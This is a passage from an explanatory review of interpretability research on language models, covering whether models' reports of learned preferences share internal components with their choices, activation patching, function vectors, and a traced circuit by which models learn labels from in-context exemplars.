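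To compare the two stages, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models on one new character each, starting one model of each pair from the earlier stage and the other from the later stage. All the models chose well, but only those from the later stage reported their weights accurately. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and the researchers scored how much each of its components contributed to choices and, separately, to reports. The similarity between the two sets of scores, where 1 means an identical pattern, averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others.

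They then kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. In the models with accurate reports, 8 to 12 times fewer components were enough to reproduce a given share of the adapter's effect. The models therefore seem to have used some of the same stored preferences for both choices and reports.

The location of those preferences may explain why. In the models with accurate reports, the adapter's contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the others, the peak for reports was also at layer 38, but the peak for choices was at layer 49. That may be too late for the part of the network that produces reports to use the preferences. An experiment with the 40-layer Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. The model gave much more accurate reports when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

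The similarity score can't yet be used to check a single model, because the two groups overlapped. Some models with accurate reports had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these reports might be right without being grounded. The groups also differed in how long their starting models had been trained, which could explain some of the gap. The preferences were simple weighted sums learned through fine-tuning, so the same signature might not appear when a model reports a rule it has just learned from exemplars.

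## What internal circuits show about learning from exemplars

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside a model to see whether its reports and its choices had a common source. Researchers have used similar experiments to study how a model gets from exemplars to an answer, which attribution scores for the prompt don't show. The most detailed results are for prompts in which the model labels short sentences.

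### Moving activations from one prompt to another

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text. This list, called the residual stream, starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds something to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at a token as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ aⱼ(ℓ)

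Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and aⱼ(ℓ) is the output of attention head j. The term m(ℓ) comes from the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, so only attention heads move information between tokens.

An attention head computes a query vector from the current token's residual stream, and a key and a value vector for each token up to and including the current one, from that token's residual stream. A token's attention weight depends on how well its key matches the query, and its value is the information the head takes from that token.

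In activation patching, researchers copy a component's activations from one run of a model into another to find out what the component contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. Patching can only trace the difference between the two prompts. For example, patching a component that only registers that the text is English changes nothing, because its activations are the same in both runs.

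The direction of copying also affects which heads the method finds. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Rome". Overwriting one with its Louvre activations changes little, because the other still works. Deleting one of two sentences that give the same launch date changes little for the same reason. Copying in the other direction finds both heads, since restoring either one in the Louvre run brings back "Rome". If producing "Rome" takes both heads, overwriting either one has an effect, but restoring only one doesn't.

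### Induction heads and function vectors

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed an early explanation of in-context learning based on induction heads. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more probable as the next one. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", such a head helps predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs".

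A model can give the opposite of a word even when that opposite isn't in the prompt, which copying alone can't explain. Todd and colleagues ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on many prompts whose exemplars showed the same task. They averaged the output of each of ten influential heads over these prompts and summed the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt had no exemplars, and from 39.1% to 90.8% when it had exemplars with shuffled labels.

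*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two explanations in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Disabling the heads that contribute most to function vectors greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with exemplars. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the function-vector heads stayed intact. The earlier work had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so the two kinds of head are related.

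A function vector represents the task as a whole, so it doesn't show how a particular exemplar affects the answer.

### A lookup table in the prompt

Gao and Gao traced that process in three models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. This example is a shortened version of the kind of prompt they used:

```
The omelette came with melted cheese → foo
A warm and beautifully acted film → bar
I laughed from start to finish → bar
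He let the steak rest before slicing it →
```

Sentences about food are labeled "foo" and sentences of praise are labeled "bar", so the answer is "foo". The model can learn this pattern only from the prompt, because the labels have no relevant meaning of their own.

The model turns each label token into something like a row of a lookup table. The token's residual stream already contains the label's identity. In the middle layers, about 20 heads attend from the label back to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class to the stream. The first label token then holds both "foo" and the information that its sentence was about food.

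At the final arrow, the model computes the class of the new sentence. About 90 heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare this class with the classes stored at the label tokens and copy the labels whose classes match. In the example, they attend most to the first label and copy "foo". Later heads and MLPs turn the result into probabilities. About two dozen other heads, called brakes, make the most recent label, here "bar", less probable.

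### Testing the lookup

Gao and Gao tested these steps with pairs of prompts that differed in only one way. The table shows how two such changes affected Qwen's log-probability margin for the right label. The last two columns show how much the margin shifted when the researchers patched only the values or only the keys that eight strong readers take from the label tokens. The two rows use different sets of prompts.

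| Change | Full effect (nats) | Values only | Keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" swapped throughout | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One exemplar's sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The effect of swapping labels passed through the values, and that of changing a sentence passed through the keys, as one would expect if the model searches by class and retrieves a label. Patching the values at the label tokens across layers 21 to 29 produced 86% of the label swap's effect. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the class seems to matter rather than the wording.

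To measure the readers' role, the researchers took the outputs of 20 readers from a prompt in which one sentence belonged to the other class. This produced 60% of the full change in the margin in Qwen, about half in Llama, and all of it in SmolLM3.

No single reader was necessary. Disabling the most important one lowered Qwen's margin by only 0.09 nats, while disabling 20 together lowered it by 0.74 nats. Disabling 20 random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. Gao and Gao explain that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

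Most attention heads also give little indication of which exemplar is relevant. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the majority copy label information almost at random, while a minority attend mainly to the correct labels. This may be one reason attention weights mostly failed to identify the deciding exemplar in Ye and colleagues' tests.

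Disabling 24 brake heads raised Qwen's margin by 1.39 nats, almost tripling it, while disabling random heads raised it by 0.22. But without the brake heads, the model preferred whichever label came last. The reader heads attend more to later exemplars, and the brake heads normally compensate for this.

### When no label repeats

A reader's attention weights have to add up to 1, even when there is nothing useful to copy. In these models, the spare attention goes to the first position in the prompt. Gao and Gao describe a reader's attention to the matching labels with a formula that can be written as

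m = n eᴸ / (n eᴸ + (N − n) + S)

N is the number of label tokens, and n is the number whose class matches that of the new sentence. L measures how much better the reader's query vector matches the keys of these n labels than the keys of the other labels. S is the combined weight of the first position and the rest of the prompt.

The formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama when its constants were fitted separately for each head. It did worse on prompts with 18 exemplars, where it overestimated the attention to matching labels for more than 90% of heads. Adding matching labels mostly spread the same amount of attention over more labels.

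The size of S depends on whether any label has appeared twice. Sixteen heads in Qwen's early layers attend from each label to earlier copies of it, and other heads combine the results into a signal at the final arrow. This repeat signal mainly weakens the match between the readers' query vectors and the first position, which leaves more attention for the labels. Disabling the 16 heads removed about half of the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeats. Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from.

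They also added the signal artificially to prompts in which every label was different. For three strong readers, this lowered the first position's matching score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels. A random change of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

The signal's influence differs between models. When four exemplars had four different labels, Qwen answered with one of those labels in 10% of cases and Llama in 67%. Disabling the heads that detect repeats moved the signal in the expected direction in all three models but affected the answers as predicted only in Qwen.

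A repeat signal could be useful because most text contains no exemplars, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao tested this idea by training small transformers from scratch. When copying the matching label always gave the right answer, the models developed no repeat signal. Gao and Gao then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five training runs learned this version of the task, and all four developed a repeat signal.

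### A "bar" exemplar that gets credit for "foo"

The repeat signal could make leave-one-out scores misleading. This is an inference from the circuit, not an experiment that Gao and Gao report.

In the steak prompt, "bar" is the only label that appears twice. Deleting the line "I laughed from start to finish → bar" leaves one "foo" and one "bar". The lookup should then switch off, making "foo" less probable even though the omelette exemplar is still there. Leave-one-out would therefore give the deleted "bar" exemplar a positive score for the answer "foo".

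The formula gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose L is 2 and S is 5, with almost all of S due to the first position. With one matching label out of three, 51% of a reader's attention goes to "foo". If deleting a "bar" exemplar only removed a competitor, this would rise to 55%. But if the deletion also closes the lookup and raises the first position's relative score by 3.25 nats, a change Gao and Gao measured in one reader, S becomes about 26 times as large and the reader's attention to "foo" falls to 5%.

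The leave-one-out score would correctly measure the effect of the deletion, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the sentence about laughing provided evidence for "foo", when only the second "bar" mattered. A contrastive score might not solve this, because turning off the lookup also reduces the advantage of "foo" over "bar". A positive interaction between the two "bar" exemplars would show that they matter together, but not that a repeated word is the cause.

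Given this circuit, a better test would add two exemplars from a third class, both labeled "vex", so that the prompt still contains a repeated label after the deletion. The "bar" exemplar should then lose most of its credit for "foo". The effect should be easier to find in Qwen than in Llama, where the lookup often happens even without a repeated label.

### When the labels are real words

With labels such as "animal" and "food", the model can also answer from what the words mean. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by running each prompt once with the normal labels and once with them exchanged. If R is the part of the margin that follows the exemplars and P is the part that follows the words' meanings, then

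normal margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P

In Qwen3-0.6B, R was 1.07 and P was 1.10, so the influences nearly cancelled and the flipped margin was −0.03. In Qwen3-8B, R was 3.90 and P was 2.85, giving a flipped margin of 1.05. Both models had readers, brakes and a working repeat signal, so the larger model's ability to follow flipped labels requires only a change in how strong the existing components are.

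### Exemplars that differ only in their labels

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, studied exemplars in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used film reviews from SST-2 and questions from TREC, which fall into six categories. The prompts in each pair had the same exemplars in the same order and the same final question, and differed only in which label stood for which class.

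The researchers took the information that attention heads draw from chosen positions in one prompt and substituted it into the run on the other. They then measured how much of the difference in the response's log-probability this recovered. The table shows the range across the three models:

| Positions patched | SST-2 (% recovered) | TREC (% recovered) |
|---|---|---|
| All exemplar tokens | 96.2 to 99.8 | 97.0 to 99.4 |
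| Label tokens only | 95.1 to 98.7 | 90.9 to 98.8 |
| Input tokens only | 2.4 to 4.4 | 1.6 to 11.1 |
| Comparable tokens outside the exemplars | −1.0 to 0.1 | −0.7 to −0.1 |

The near-complete recovery in the top row is not very surprising, because the prompts differ only in their exemplars, so any difference between the answers has to originate there. Similarly, Gao and Gao proved for their own label swap that patching the keys and values of every changed token in every layer always reproduces the full effect, even in an untrained transformer. Patching therefore becomes informative when it covers only some layers or some kinds of information.

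The low recovery from input tokens shows that little of the effect travels from a label through the sentences that follow it. The sentences may still matter, but this comparison can't test that because both prompts contain the same ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly warns that patching can miss parts of a circuit that the model needs for the task if their activations don't differ between the two prompts in a pair.

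Two of Chen and colleagues' other tests are more informative. In the first, they broke the pairing between inputs and labels but kept all of them in the prompt. The share of answers that followed the intended mapping fell from 79–85% to 42–54% on SST-2, and from 66–73% to 17–26% on TREC. In the second, they weakened the information coming from the exemplars, which lowered accuracy by 9 to 29 percentage points more than weakening other positions did. The difference was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of model and task.

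When a model had chosen the wrong label, amplifying the exemplars' contribution with a weight of 16 corrected it in only 22.5% of cases.

### Limits of the circuit evidence

Gao and Gao's account covers tasks with short sentences, one-token labels, mostly two classes, and up to 12 exemplars. The main models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the largest has 8 billion. The circuit partly carried over to the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B, a model people might use. There, the 189 heads identified in the base model retained 79% of the part of the margin that follows the exemplars.

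The circuit retrieves a label by class and has no step that works out a rule, so it doesn't explain the letter puzzle. When the class depended on something like a word's third letter, Qwen never learned the task, however many exemplars the prompt contained. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a case closer to the puzzle, in which Gemma-2 9B had to learn from exemplars that every sum should be one too high. Patching pointed to a few attention heads that may write "add one" into the residual stream. The study left the MLPs for later work, so it doesn't fully explain how the model does the addition.

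The choice of intervention can also change the result. To test whether the named heads were sufficient, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of all other heads with average values. When the averages came from ordinary text, the model no longer favoured the right label, and the named heads did no better than random ones. When the replacements came from similar prompts, 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin in favour of the right label and clearly beat a random set.

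Patching one head at a time has the same weakness as deleting one sentence at a time. It measures a head's effect while the others behave normally, so it can miss how that effect would change if another head changed too. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) compared patching single components with patching two together. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they were looking for was more than ten times as visible with joint patching. They then tested two connected heads in GPT-2 small, in a known circuit that chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The single-head measurement was therefore reliable in that case, but the joint experiment was needed to show this.

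Even a circuit that passes such tests may be one of several valid descriptions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models performing a copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but those specific to one group of tokens generally helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance. The list of connections a search finds can therefore depend partly on chance. The roles in Gao and Gao's account are probably more stable than its list of heads, since different heads filled similar roles in the three models.

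Circuit research also requires a model's weights and activations, which companies often withhold. Patching works best with paired prompts that match token for token. Even with an open model, it is hard to construct such a pair for a long document or to reduce an open-ended response to a choice between two labels. In these cases, changing the prompt and observing the output is usually the only practical way to test what a response depended on.
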